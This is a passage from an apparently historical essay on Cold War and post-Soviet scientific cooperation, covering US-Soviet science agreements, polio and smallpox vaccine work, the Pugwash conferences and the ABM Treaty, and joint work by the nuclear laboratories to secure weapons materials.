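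Mutual dependence also exposes each partner to the other's faults. Air has been leaking for years from a passage in one of the Russian modules. In November 2024 the chairman of a NASA advisory committee reported that American and Russian engineers still disagreed about the cause and how dangerous the cracks were. Neither side can simply walk away from this disagreement the way the seismologists of 1959 walked away from theirs.

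The partnership has continued through more than four years of war. On 14 July 2026 the head of Roscosmos announced that the two countries would operate the station through 2030, although the leaks had strained relations between the agencies, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). In August NASA's station manager said the agency intended to extend the exchange of crew seats by another 12 to 18 months, according to Revtov's *NASA and Roscosmos may extend the agreement on cross-flights to the ISS* (2026). The two governments have also worked out a joint plan to wind down flights in late 2030. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the July talks had also touched on shared technical standards that each country could use on its own future stations.

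## Why did many official science agreements produce little while vaccine work succeeded?

The Apollo-Soyuz mission flew under one of eleven science agreements that the American and Soviet governments signed between 1972 and 1974. The other ten had no launch date to meet, and parts of them produced little. Cooperation on vaccines went much better. From 1959, Soviet scientists gave an American polio vaccine to millions of people, and both countries helped the World Health Organization (WHO) stop the spread of smallpox by 1977.

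### How official exchange worked

The exchange agreement of January 1958 dealt mostly with education, culture and information. At Soviet request, it also invited the two academies of sciences to arrange their own programme, which they did in 1959. *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), by the American academy's research arm, the National Research Council, recounts that Moscow mainly wanted contacts in technology. Washington often withheld approval for these until the Soviets accepted American cultural and information programmes.

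The academies exchanged individual scientists, at first for a few weeks and from the late 1960s for up to a year. Visits peaked in the mid-1970s at 167 person-months a year in each direction, then fell to 50 in the early 1980s because the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme, had cut its budget. Universities ran a separate exchange of young scholars, which did not regain its 1963 size until 1974, according to Byrnes (1976) in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. Politics also interfered early on. During the U-2 pilot's trial in 1960, the Soviet government expelled two American participants and the Soviet academy postponed visits by others, Byrnes writes.

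Through their agreements of 1972 to 1974, the US and Soviet governments wanted scientists to solve problems together instead of only visiting one another. The agreements covered science and technology, the environment, health, space, atomic energy, agriculture, transport, oceans, energy, housing and the artificial heart. Under the broadest agreement, on science and technology, a joint commission met about once a year and approved topics that joint working groups had proposed. *A Progress Report on United States-Soviet Union Cooperative Programs* (1975), by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, reported that the commission had approved 44 projects in nine fields by the end of 1973. The project teams had held only nine meetings, at least five of them on the same two projects.

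Even simple steps took months. On 21 May 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information about water. The Soviet reply was dated 15 August, and the Bureau received a translation on 30 September. The Soviets proposed sending 22 people in late October, but the Bureau no longer had time to prepare before cold weather set in, so it postponed the visit.

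Only the space project had its own funding. Other agencies paid for travel and interpreters from existing programme budgets, and some might have needed new legal authority to cover Soviet guests' expenses. One university had $50,000 for a project on chemical reactors, but its coordinator could not find a qualified American who spoke Russian and would take part. Some of the delay was deliberate. The National Science Foundation told GAO that the United States was holding back work on computers to avoid a one-way transfer of technology.

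### What the evaluations found

The programme was less than two years old when the auditors reviewed it, so its slow start did not prove that it had failed. Later evaluators had more evidence. In 1977 a panel under the economist Carl Kaysen reviewed the academy exchanges, using surveys of more than 100 American participants. The panel found substantial scientific benefits for the United States but placed more value on less tangible benefits, such as keeping up with Soviet research and widening the scientific community. It concluded that Americans had probably taught more than they had learned, but expected the exchange to become more equal. It was not very worried about technology leaks, because most of the work was basic research. The panel's evidence came largely from people who had chosen to go and were therefore likely to value the trips.

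Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee evaluated the science and technology agreement after it had ended. Their book, *Cooperation in Science and Technology* (1986), compares the activities, participants, funding and publications of its eleven working groups. *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey's review of the book, explains that a few groups started quickly and did respectable work, several had little to show, and some late starters had hardly begun when the agreement ended. Moore's *Échanges scientifiques et transferts de technologie* (1986) also found that the value to the United States varied widely by field. The agreement did not bring the political benefits its founders had hoped for.

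The National Research Council counted more than 25 American evaluations of US-Soviet cooperation from the 1970s and early 1980s, and found that they broadly agreed. The best projects had a narrow, specific objective and partners of roughly equal skill. Americans gained most in fields where Soviet research was strong, such as theoretical physics and mathematics. Funding rose and fell with political relations, which did a lot of damage.

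Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, testified in January 1980 that Soviet methods of treating waste water would have cost $55 million to develop in the United States, and that Soviet data on nuclear fusion had saved about $10 million and up to two years of experiments (U.S. Congress, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). Press was defending a programme his own administration ran, and his estimates depend on a guess about what Americans would otherwise have done. The Congressional Research Service (1977) raised a similar problem in its study of the oceans agreement. The Soviets had joined an American deep-sea drilling project before the agreement took effect, so the agreement was not the reason they joined, though it did seem to have helped a joint study of ocean currents called POLYMODE.

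The most common complaint was about access. American participants were volunteers, while Soviet authorities decided which of their scientists could travel and told Soviet laboratories which guests to receive. Press testified that under the transport agreement the Soviets had repeatedly broken promises to show Americans their technology for moving ships through ice, apparently because the navy objected. The United States responded by renewing the agreement for two years instead of five. Press also saw improvement, since the Soviets had recently begun to send younger, more capable scientists, including Jews, on longer visits. The United States also denied some visas, kept Soviet visitors out of certain laboratories and limited what Americans could discuss with them.

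Critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), argued that the arrangement favoured Moscow. An academy panel under Dale Corson reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of military technology from the United States, but that very little of it came through universities and open science. The panel also found that the Soviets had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to gather information outside their fields. Americans gained useful knowledge too. According to American officials' notes in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, an American participant in a joint project on polymer concrete used what he had learned to win a contract for building MX missile bases.

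### What survived Afghanistan and Poland

After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration cut activities under the agreements but kept the agreements in place. On 7 January 1980 it told Moscow that it was postponing three high-level meetings, on agriculture, housing and health. It also withheld a large component for a joint experiment in generating electricity. The State Department then reviewed every planned visit and allowed only those that were of particular scientific interest to the United States or had a humanitarian purpose. A Soviet group could still come to discuss fire resistance in buildings, but a delegation on science policy could not, because a deputy minister was leading it.

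Ronald Reagan went further in response to martial law in Poland. He let the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology lapse in mid-1982. After the Korean airliner disaster of September 1983, his administration stopped negotiating to renew the transport agreement. The other seven stayed in force, and a State Department paper from around the end of that year put their activity at less than 20 per cent of the 1979 level. Some fields fell much further than others:

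| Agreement | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 | Status at the end of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | In force |
| Health and artificial heart (two agreements) | 54% | In force |
| Transport | 50% | Suspended |
| Environment | 45% | In force |
| Agriculture | 21% | In force |
| Science and technology | 11% | Lapsed |
| World oceans | 5% | In force |
| Energy | 0% | Lapsed |

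Officials acknowledged in the paper that keeping the agreements had not preserved the cooperation. In five fields, they wrote, the government had "retained the cooperative structure while watching them atrophy". They also noted that space, where Washington had ended its agreement to punish Moscow, was one of the few fields in which the United States had clearly gained more than it gave.

The working group on metrology, the science of measurement, listed many projects but did little. In the 1981 fiscal year it had eight active projects, on subjects such as high voltage and the standards for measuring radiation. The only visit that year was by two Soviet scientists for two weeks, and the American side spent at most $10,000. The next year the group planned ten projects and held one meeting, which cost the Americans about $2,500, but did nothing else. Secrecy cannot explain this inactivity, because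 the group dealt almost entirely with published, unclassified methods.

The health programme was far more active. American and Soviet doctors were following 1,648 heart patients under common rules to compare surgery with drug treatment. Virologists exchanged samples of new influenza strains, and Soviet scientists recommended one of the American samples as a reserve strain for vaccines. Another group worked on a long-standing disagreement over whether weak microwaves affect the nervous system. Scientists in both countries exposed rats to the same low doses, and both found changes in blood and behaviour that Americans had not seen at such levels before. To find out why Soviet laboratories usually reported effects at lower doses than American ones, they then planned a second experiment with identical methods, the kind of joint work that the two delegations of seismologists never tried in 1959.

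Less official contacts also continued. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that in December 1980 chemists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still meeting Soviet colleagues under a programme begun in 1973, and that they hardly mentioned politics.

### The argument over a boycott

Many American scientists were angrier about Andrei Sakharov's exile in January 1980 than about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even before the exile, some 2,400 were refusing contact with Soviet scientists until the authorities released the imprisoned human rights campaigners Yuri Orlov and Anatoly Shcharansky. In February 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars, workshops and new projects for six months, and later extended the suspension until 1985. It left individual visits to each scientist's conscience and exempted talks on arms control.

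Supporters of a boycott argued that Soviet leaders badly wanted American science and should not get it while they were jailing scientists. Ordinary contact also lent respectability to people who had joined in the persecution, such as the 40 members of the Soviet academy who signed a public attack on Sakharov in 1973. Philip Handler, president of the American academy, warned his Soviet counterpart that year that harming Sakharov would damage cooperation, and he believed the warning gave Sakharov some protection. If he was right, the threat of a boycott worked for a while.

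Handler nevertheless opposed a complete break. The Soviet émigré Valentin Turchin wanted Americans to boycott a meeting in Hamburg of scientists from 35 countries. Handler replied that the Soviets needed to hear the protests face to face, though he had little hope that they would listen, and that "if we stop talking, we will have given up." He also disliked the idea of a government ban, because he thought a refusal meant more when it came from an individual scientist. When a researcher who had planned a trip to the Soviet Union asked what Handler would do, Handler said that he would not go.

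The results favoured Handler, though not decisively. By 1985 the leaders of the American academy had concluded that their contacts in Moscow were too weak to help anyone, and resumed broad cooperation while Sakharov was still in exile. The 1986 agreement briefly mentioned "the environment affecting cooperation", which the National Academies describe as a way of raising human rights. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow that December. The boycott may have added to the pressure on Gorbachev, but he had many other reasons to want better relations with the West.

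### Testing Sabin's vaccine in the Soviet Union

Scientists began cooperating on polio before any exchange agreement existed. After a severe outbreak, a Soviet delegation visited the United States early in 1956, and American specialists travelled to the Soviet Union in return. GAO calls this the first reciprocal exchange of medical scientists. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, visited that summer and agreed to supply the weakened poliovirus strains he was using to develop an oral vaccine.

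Sabin needed a large unvaccinated population to test his live-virus vaccine. By then millions of American children had received Jonas Salk's injected killed-virus vaccine. After a faulty batch of Salk's vaccine caused an epidemic in 1955, American officials were also wary of a vaccine made from live virus. The Soviet Union had thousands of polio cases a year and not enough good vaccine. Anatoly Smorodintsev in Leningrad first tested Sabin's strains on small groups, checking whether the virus regained its strength as it spread from child to child. Mikhail Chumakov's institute in Moscow then manufactured the vaccine in bulk from Sabin's samples. About 15 million people had taken it by the end of 1959, and more than 77 million by the end of 1960.

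These were Soviet figures, and the mass campaign had no placebo group, so American specialists had reason to be sceptical. In 1959 WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist at Yale, to examine the laboratories and records, and her favourable report did much to persuade the Americans. The United States licensed the three strains between August 1961 and March 1962. By the mid-1960s, annual polio cases in the Soviet Union had fallen from more than ten thousand to a few hundred, though polio has still not been eradicated worldwide.

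### Eradicating smallpox

At WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis in 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. The member states adopted the plan the next year, and the Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which could survive in hot countries. The campaign progressed slowly for the next seven years. WHO gave it few staff and little money, and both WHO and the United States were concentrating on malaria.

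WHO began an intensified smallpox programme on 1 January 1967, with a regular budget of $2.4 million a year and a ten-year target. Smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the programme from Geneva. The Soviet Union supplied most of the donated vaccine, more than 1.4 billion doses over two decades, while the United States gave about 190 million doses and much of the outside money and staff. An American company let WHO use its two-pronged needle, which needed only a quarter as much vaccine, without charge. Field teams also learned to search for outbreaks and vaccinate everyone around them instead of trying to vaccinate whole populations.

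WHO checked countries' claims about vaccine quality and smallpox cases. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine samples, including Soviet batches, and laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow examined material from suspected cases. A country had to search actively for cases and find none for two years before an international commission would visit and certify it. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. A global commission certified eradication on 9 December 1979, about two weeks before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and WHO's assembly declared it the following May.

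### Which explanations fit?

Low secrecy, the most obvious explanation, does not account for the difference on its own. The metrology group had almost no secrets to protect and still did very little. Smallpox work was also more militarily sensitive than it looked, because Soviet weapons scientists were growing the virus while the health ministry was helping to eradicate it. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ weapons programme, later said that the programme had developed a weapon from a strain that a Soviet medical team brought back from India in 1967.

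The other explanations are easier to compare side by side:

| Case | Countable goal | Mutual need | Third party in charge | Dedicated money and staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine tests, 1956–1960 | Yes | Strong | No, but WHO inspected | Yes | Vaccine in wide use |
| Smallpox, 1959–1966 | Yes | Strong | Yes | Very little | Slow progress |
| Smallpox, 1967–1977 | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes | Spread of the disease stopped |
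| Heart disease studies, 1972–1982 | Partly | Moderate | No | Some | Shared data and publications |
| Metrology group, 1981–1982 | No | Weak | No | Very little | Plans and one meeting |

A countable goal helped, because everyone could see whether smallpox cases were falling. But slow progress before 1967 shows that this was not enough, even with a neutral organisation in charge. The malaria campaign is stronger evidence. WHO set out to eradicate malaria in 1955, with generous American funding, and gave up the goal in 1969 after mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticides. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because its vaccine gave lasting protection and its virus lived only in humans. Some of the success therefore came from biology rather than from how the two countries organised their cooperation.

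Mutual need is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Sabin could not have run his polio vaccine trial in the United States, and the Soviets wanted his strains. Neither country could stop travellers from bringing in smallpox until other countries had eliminated it. The more productive bilateral projects also gave Americans something they could not get at home, such as medical data from long spaceflights, Soviet research ships, or a second population in which to study heart disease. In many other projects, the American laboratory could continue its work without its Soviet partner.

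A third party was useful but not essential. Sabin and Chumakov did most of their work directly, and WHO mainly contributed an inspector whom outsiders trusted. The smallpox campaign needed more from WHO because teams had to work in dozens of countries, some of which would not have welcomed Americans or Soviets acting alone.

The cases cannot show how much each of the changes of 1967 mattered, because the money, the staff, the needle and the new search method arrived within a few years of one another. They also cannot show whether the vaccine campaigns would have survived the crisis that broke the science agreements. Smallpox cooperation lasted through the Cuban missile crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but the work was finished before relations collapsed at the end of 1979. The health agreement was still in force then, and American participation in it fell by about half.

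## Did private meetings of scientists change what governments did?

The vaccine campaigns had measurable results, but the effects of private talks about nuclear weapons are much harder to judge. The best-known talks were the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran them for many years. They were mainly Track 2 dialogue, so they don't count as a joint technical body. The strongest claim for their influence is that they helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defences in 1972. American scientists changed the minds of some influential Soviet colleagues, but nobody has shown conclusively that those colleagues then persuaded Soviet leaders.

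### How the conferences worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed. It urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger of the hydrogen bomb. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who had an estate there, paid for the meeting.

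*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the conferences worked. A small Continuing Committee chose the participants and invited them as individuals. The participants met in private for three to five days, then published a statement of their main findings. Attendance had grown to 175 by 1962, too many for detailed discussion. The organisers added working groups in 1961 and study groups in 1964, on subjects such as European security and biological weapons.

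Rotblat said that participants came "representing nobody but ourselves". But the organisers also wanted well-connected people, because they hoped to pass ideas quietly to governments (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). Some of the Americans were close to power. Around 1960 Jerome Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty belonged to the same arms control seminar as Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, two future national security advisers. Doty later led the American side of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller, bilateral offshoot of Pugwash.

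### The argument against missile defence

By the early 1960s, some American scientists thought that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one country built these defences, the other's cheapest response would be to add enough warheads to overwhelm them. Defences could also tempt a country to strike first. For example, if each country has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200, a country that launches all its missiles gets 800 through. If those destroy 800 of the other side's missiles on the ground, only 200 remain for retaliation, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. In a crisis, each government would know that the other could escape retaliation this way.

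American scientists pressed this argument on Soviet colleagues in 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, and in other conversations. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), they also said that a determined enemy could defeat any ABM system, and proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. The argument was new to most of the Soviet delegates. Soviet forces at the time planned to strike first if they believed an American attack was coming, so Soviet planners did not see a first-strike advantage as a problem.

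Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Moscow archives, made the fullest case for Pugwash's influence in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Rani tests that case claim by claim in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The best evidence of persuasion concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who knew him before and after those meetings credited them with the change. But scientists who had tried to persuade him would naturally think they had succeeded, and other sources differ on his views.

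Soviet scientists also later credited American physicists with changing Soviet views on missile defence. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. A new Committee of Soviet Scientists then wrote to American colleagues. According to von Hippel (2013), the committee recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and would provoke an arms race, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The committee was campaigning against SDI, so it had a reason to remind Americans of their old argument, though less reason to admit that Soviet physicists had learned it from them.

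### From the scientists to the Kremlin

The evidence that the meetings influenced Soviet leaders is thinner. Soviet participants and their superiors in the Academy of Sciences knew Leonid Brezhnev, Premier Aleksei Kosygin and members of the official arms control commission. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement attracted the leadership's attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December. The Soviet government later made the Americans' strategic argument in public and in private. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist had made the case directly to a leader. Von Hippel credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade the Soviet government.

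Millionshchikov did claim success for Pugwash in a report he drafted for the Soviet academy's leadership in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he was trying to justify continued government support for the Soviet group. The report shows what he thought would impress his superiors, but it is poor evidence of what influenced Brezhnev.

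### Other reasons for the treaty

The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. Soviet leaders had several reasons to accept these limits.

Soviet leaders may have concluded that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) did not work. Soviet ABM projects had gone badly, and if Brezhnev's advisers already thought an effective defence was impossible, he gave up very little by signing the ABM Treaty. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that Soviet officials were still optimistic enough about ABMs for the scientists' warnings to matter. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington, but that alone would probably not have persuaded them to give up a weapon they believed in.

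American officials made the same argument as the scientists. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put it to the Soviet premier, Kosygin, at the Glassboro summit in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. Soviet scientists had been hearing it for more than three years by then, so any influence they had on him was slow. Soviet leaders heard the argument again from American negotiators in the arms talks that began in 1969, and would have heard it there even if Pugwash had never existed. Evangelista's supporters can reply that Soviet leaders had more reason to trust their own physicists than a foreign government that might simply want to stop a Soviet programme.

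Cost is the hardest explanation to separate from the scientists' influence. Evangelista himself lists the expense of the arms race among the reasons for Soviet restraint. But one of the scientists' main points was that an enemy could defeat an expensive defence cheaply, so a leader's worry about cost might have come from them or simply from the state of the budget.

Most plausibly, the meetings made the treaty somewhat easier to reach. Soviet leaders already had reasons to want it, and scientists they respected gave them another. Rani finds weak but positive evidence that the scientists changed their government's position, and still treats the case as a likely success for Track 2. Rani also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. The treaty probably helped more by making later negotiations easier.

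### Chosen delegates and suspicious governments

Critics said from the start that the Soviet scientists were not free to speak for themselves, and Soviet archives largely support them. Fabian Lüscher's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) shows that the Communist Party leadership approved all four members of the 1957 delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions to campaign for a ban on nuclear tests, draw attention to the Sputnik satellite, and say that peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger. The party also organised a press campaign around the first conference and had 198 scientists sign a statement backing its proposal for a test moratorium without inspections.

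Lüscher nevertheless sees the delegates as more than mouthpieces. He argues that they were loyal both to the party and to an international community of scientists, and that they managed the conflict between the two with some skill. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the first delegation, told the academy's leadership that there had been fierce political disagreements but gave few details. Partly because he had to justify further meetings, he stressed that scientists could find "a common language". Party control had loosened by the time the scientists took up missile defence.

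Official selection also gave Soviet participants a chance to influence Brezhnev, an advantage that critics tended to overlook. A dissident would have been freer to agree with the Americans but could not have influenced him. Andrei Sakharov, for example, wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and again in 1982, when he was in internal exile, but nobody delivered the second letter to the meeting in Canada he had written it for. The conference paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash* interprets both letters as criticism of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of Pugwash's dialogue.

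Western governments were suspicious too, and some American critics called Pugwash a communist front. Bundy, by then in the White House, refused to arrange the usual presidential greeting for the 1964 conference. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, admitted that he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual at the next conference because he felt people in Washington were treating it as a test. In the early 1960s the State Department also forbade some government advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. When Bundy later negotiated the founding of IIASA, he kept it well away from Pugwash, although his Soviet counterpart, Jermen Gvishiani, knew many Pugwash participants.

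The scientists also could not claim to speak for science as a whole. In his commentary in the same volume, Evangelista notes that Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both veterans of the American atomic bomb project, took opposite sides on missile defence and the test ban. So a government could usually find an eminent physicist who supported the policy it already preferred.

### What historians have concluded

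Historians who have worked in the archives are fairly confident about how Pugwash operated but much less so about its effects. Kraft and colleagues think it arguably improved the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. They add that many files remain secret and that informal diplomacy is difficult to assess. Kubbig (1998) found that newly examined sources confirmed that Pugwash was an important place for rivals to communicate, including during the Vietnam War, but also revealed its limits. Evangelista remarked in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). In his commentary for the 2020 volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, he observed that many of its chapters barely discussed Pugwash's effect on war and peace.

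This caution applies to popular accounts such as Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties without showing how. It presents today's private dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists as a similar effort.

### The academies' arms control committee

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a smaller and more formal channel, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control. Its members included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They met privately with a matching group from the Soviet academy, usually twice a year. Unlike Pugwash, which brought in new people from many countries each year, the committee let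 much the same few specialists return to a problem repeatedly. The American academy exempted these talks when it suspended joint seminars over Sakharov's exile, so they continued through the tensest years of the early 1980s.

Yevgeny Velikhov, who took part for the Soviet academy, also founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists that wrote to the Americans about SDI. Studies led by his deputy, Roald Sagdeev, advised the Soviet government to develop cheaper ways of defeating Reagan's programme rather than copy it. This advice was close to what American physicists had told Soviet visitors in the 1960s. Scientists could also learn through private contacts how the other country's politics worked. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told his hosts that cuts in offensive missiles would destroy political support for SDI in the United States, so they did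 not need to wait for new legal guarantees first.

### What such meetings could and could not do

Meetings like these could prepare ideas before governments were ready to negotiate. In the ABM case, Americans had fully developed the idea before the talks began, and Rani found no sign that Pugwash produced anything new. But the idea for the sealed seismic stations that Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed came from a Pugwash conference, so the meetings sometimes produced new proposals as well as spreading old ones.

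Scientists also learned at these meetings whom they could trust. Rani doubts that this trust extended to officials, but it mattered for practical projects, such as the 1986 project to put American seismometers in Kazakhstan, which relied on Velikhov. The meetings also kept a channel open when official relations were poor.

Participants in the private meetings could only argue from what they already knew or were allowed to say. They could not collect measurements from a test site, try out an instrument or commit their governments to anything. Scientists from both countries could agree that sealed stations might help, for example, but their governments never settled how many to install.

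China's experience shows how easily a government can withdraw its scientists from such meetings. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended four of the early Pugwash conferences, the last in Moscow in 1960. Beijing then sent nobody until 1985, though Zhou kept in touch with foreign colleagues. Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience applies neatly to China today. American and Soviet citizens had little contact, so the few scientists who met were unusually valuable to their governments, whereas Americans and Chinese have many other ways to talk. Soviet leaders also gave eminent scientists privileged access, and Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese leaders do.

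## Could weapons experts share safety methods without sharing weapons secrets?

Physicists at Pugwash could argue about missile defence without describing either country's missiles. The people who design and guard nuclear weapons find it harder to help a rival, because their most useful advice is about the weapons themselves. For example, a designer may have to describe what is inside a particular warhead to explain why it will not explode in a fire.

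Safety advice can also make a rival more dangerous. A government that fears theft or a disobedient officer may keep its warheads in storage, away from missiles and aircraft. Once it can prevent unauthorised use, it can station them near a border with less worry, and the other side then faces more weapons ready to fire.

Permissive action links raise both problems. They are locks that prevent anyone, including the soldiers guarding a nuclear weapon, from using it without authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. Members of Congress had worried that a host country's troops could seize one. By reducing that danger, the locks made it easier for Washington to keep the weapons there.

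Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, explained the locks' purpose in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Soviet readers could learn what the locks were for without learning how an American lock or warhead worked. Soviet leaders already kept tight control of their warheads, so it is hard to tell what the speech changed.

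### Why Washington helped Moscow but not Beijing

In the 1990s the American government faced the same choice with Russia and then with China. It helped Russia guard nuclear materials and move warheads more safely, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to let their experts exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. It refused to share its locks with China, although Chinese weapons scientists were interested and the two countries' laboratories were briefly in contact.

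In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares decisions about whether to share weapons safety methods and explains them by technical complexity and trust. A government can share a simple safety idea in a speech or a document. A complex method also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that experts gain by working together and rarely write down. Experts can pass this on only through long contact, which their governments will not allow unless the people involved have come to trust one another.

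| Case | What Washington could share | Complexity | Trust between experts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a lock | Low | Little, but little needed | Shared |
| Russia, 1990s | Methods for securing materials and warheads | High | Growing since 1988 | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks | High | Thin | Withheld |

The cases also fit other explanations. US officials feared that an impoverished Russia would lose control of its weapons, and had no comparable fear about China in the 1990s. They did suspect China of stealing warhead designs, which would have discouraged sharing even if the locks had been simple. Trust is also hard to measure separately from the result, because scientists who have worked together successfully tend to remember trusting each other. Ding's point about complexity is better supported, since McNaughton could share the idea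 of a lock in an afternoon and nobody could have shared a modern lock that way.

### The laboratories make contact

The American and Russian nuclear laboratories provide a better test of how much trust matters, because they worked on the same task for years while the relationship between their experts changed. They were trying to protect the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used to make bombs. Hecker (2017), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, estimated that more than a million kilograms of this material was at risk when the Soviet Union broke up, along with tens of thousands of weapons.

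Scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, and the Soviets soon suggested more joint experiments. In December 1991 Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, proposed joint research to the US Department of Energy. He argued that Soviet weapons scientists with peaceful work would be less likely to sell their skills to another country. Early in 1992 the two countries' laboratory directors visited each other. The Americans went to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, secret cities that Soviet maps left out.

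In *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 history of what followed, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge writes that the energy secretary at first allowed the laboratories to cooperate only on pure science. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contract in October 1992, for experiments with very strong magnetic fields and bursts of electric power, which they ran in 1993.

Meanwhile, diplomats made almost no progress in their negotiations on the security of nuclear materials. Congress had set aside $400 million in November 1991 to reduce the dangers of the Soviet arsenal, but only about $10 million was for securing nuclear materials. Committees in Washington drafted each message, so the two governments had only about one significant exchange every few months. In September 1993 they agreed to improve security on one production line at Elektrostal, a civilian fuel factory. That line handled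 uranium that was useless for bombs, while thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium elsewhere in the factory got no new protection.

In April 1994 Charles Curtis, a new senior official at the energy department, let the laboratories try instead. Within six weeks Hecker signed six contracts at Arzamas-16. By the end of the year, American and Russian scientists had largely finished a model security system for Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which held highly enriched uranium guarded by a decrepit fence and an unarmed night watchman. The first projects together cost less than $2 million. Half of the equipment at the demonstration was Russian and half was American.

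Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, saw the results and began showing them to hundreds of officials. American funding for this work rose from just over $40 million in the 1995 fiscal year to almost $115 million in 1997. By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine Russian sites, and the separate government-to-government programme had started at 16 others. According to Talmadge's figures, five of the laboratories' nine sites held more than a tonne each of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, compared with one of the 16 sites in the government programme.

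That comparison slightly favours the laboratories, because the governments' programme concentrated on civilian sites, which usually held less material. But the laboratories did reach the sites that Russia most wanted to keep secret, and reached some of them first. This is evidence against the usual explanation for why cooperation starts well and then slows down, that partners begin with the easy jobs.

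In 2016, Hecker edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume collection on the partnerships. His epilogue argues that cooperation on physics prepared the way for cooperation on security, because the weapons scientists learned from their joint experiments how alike they were, including in their loyalty to their own countries.

### Proof without a visit

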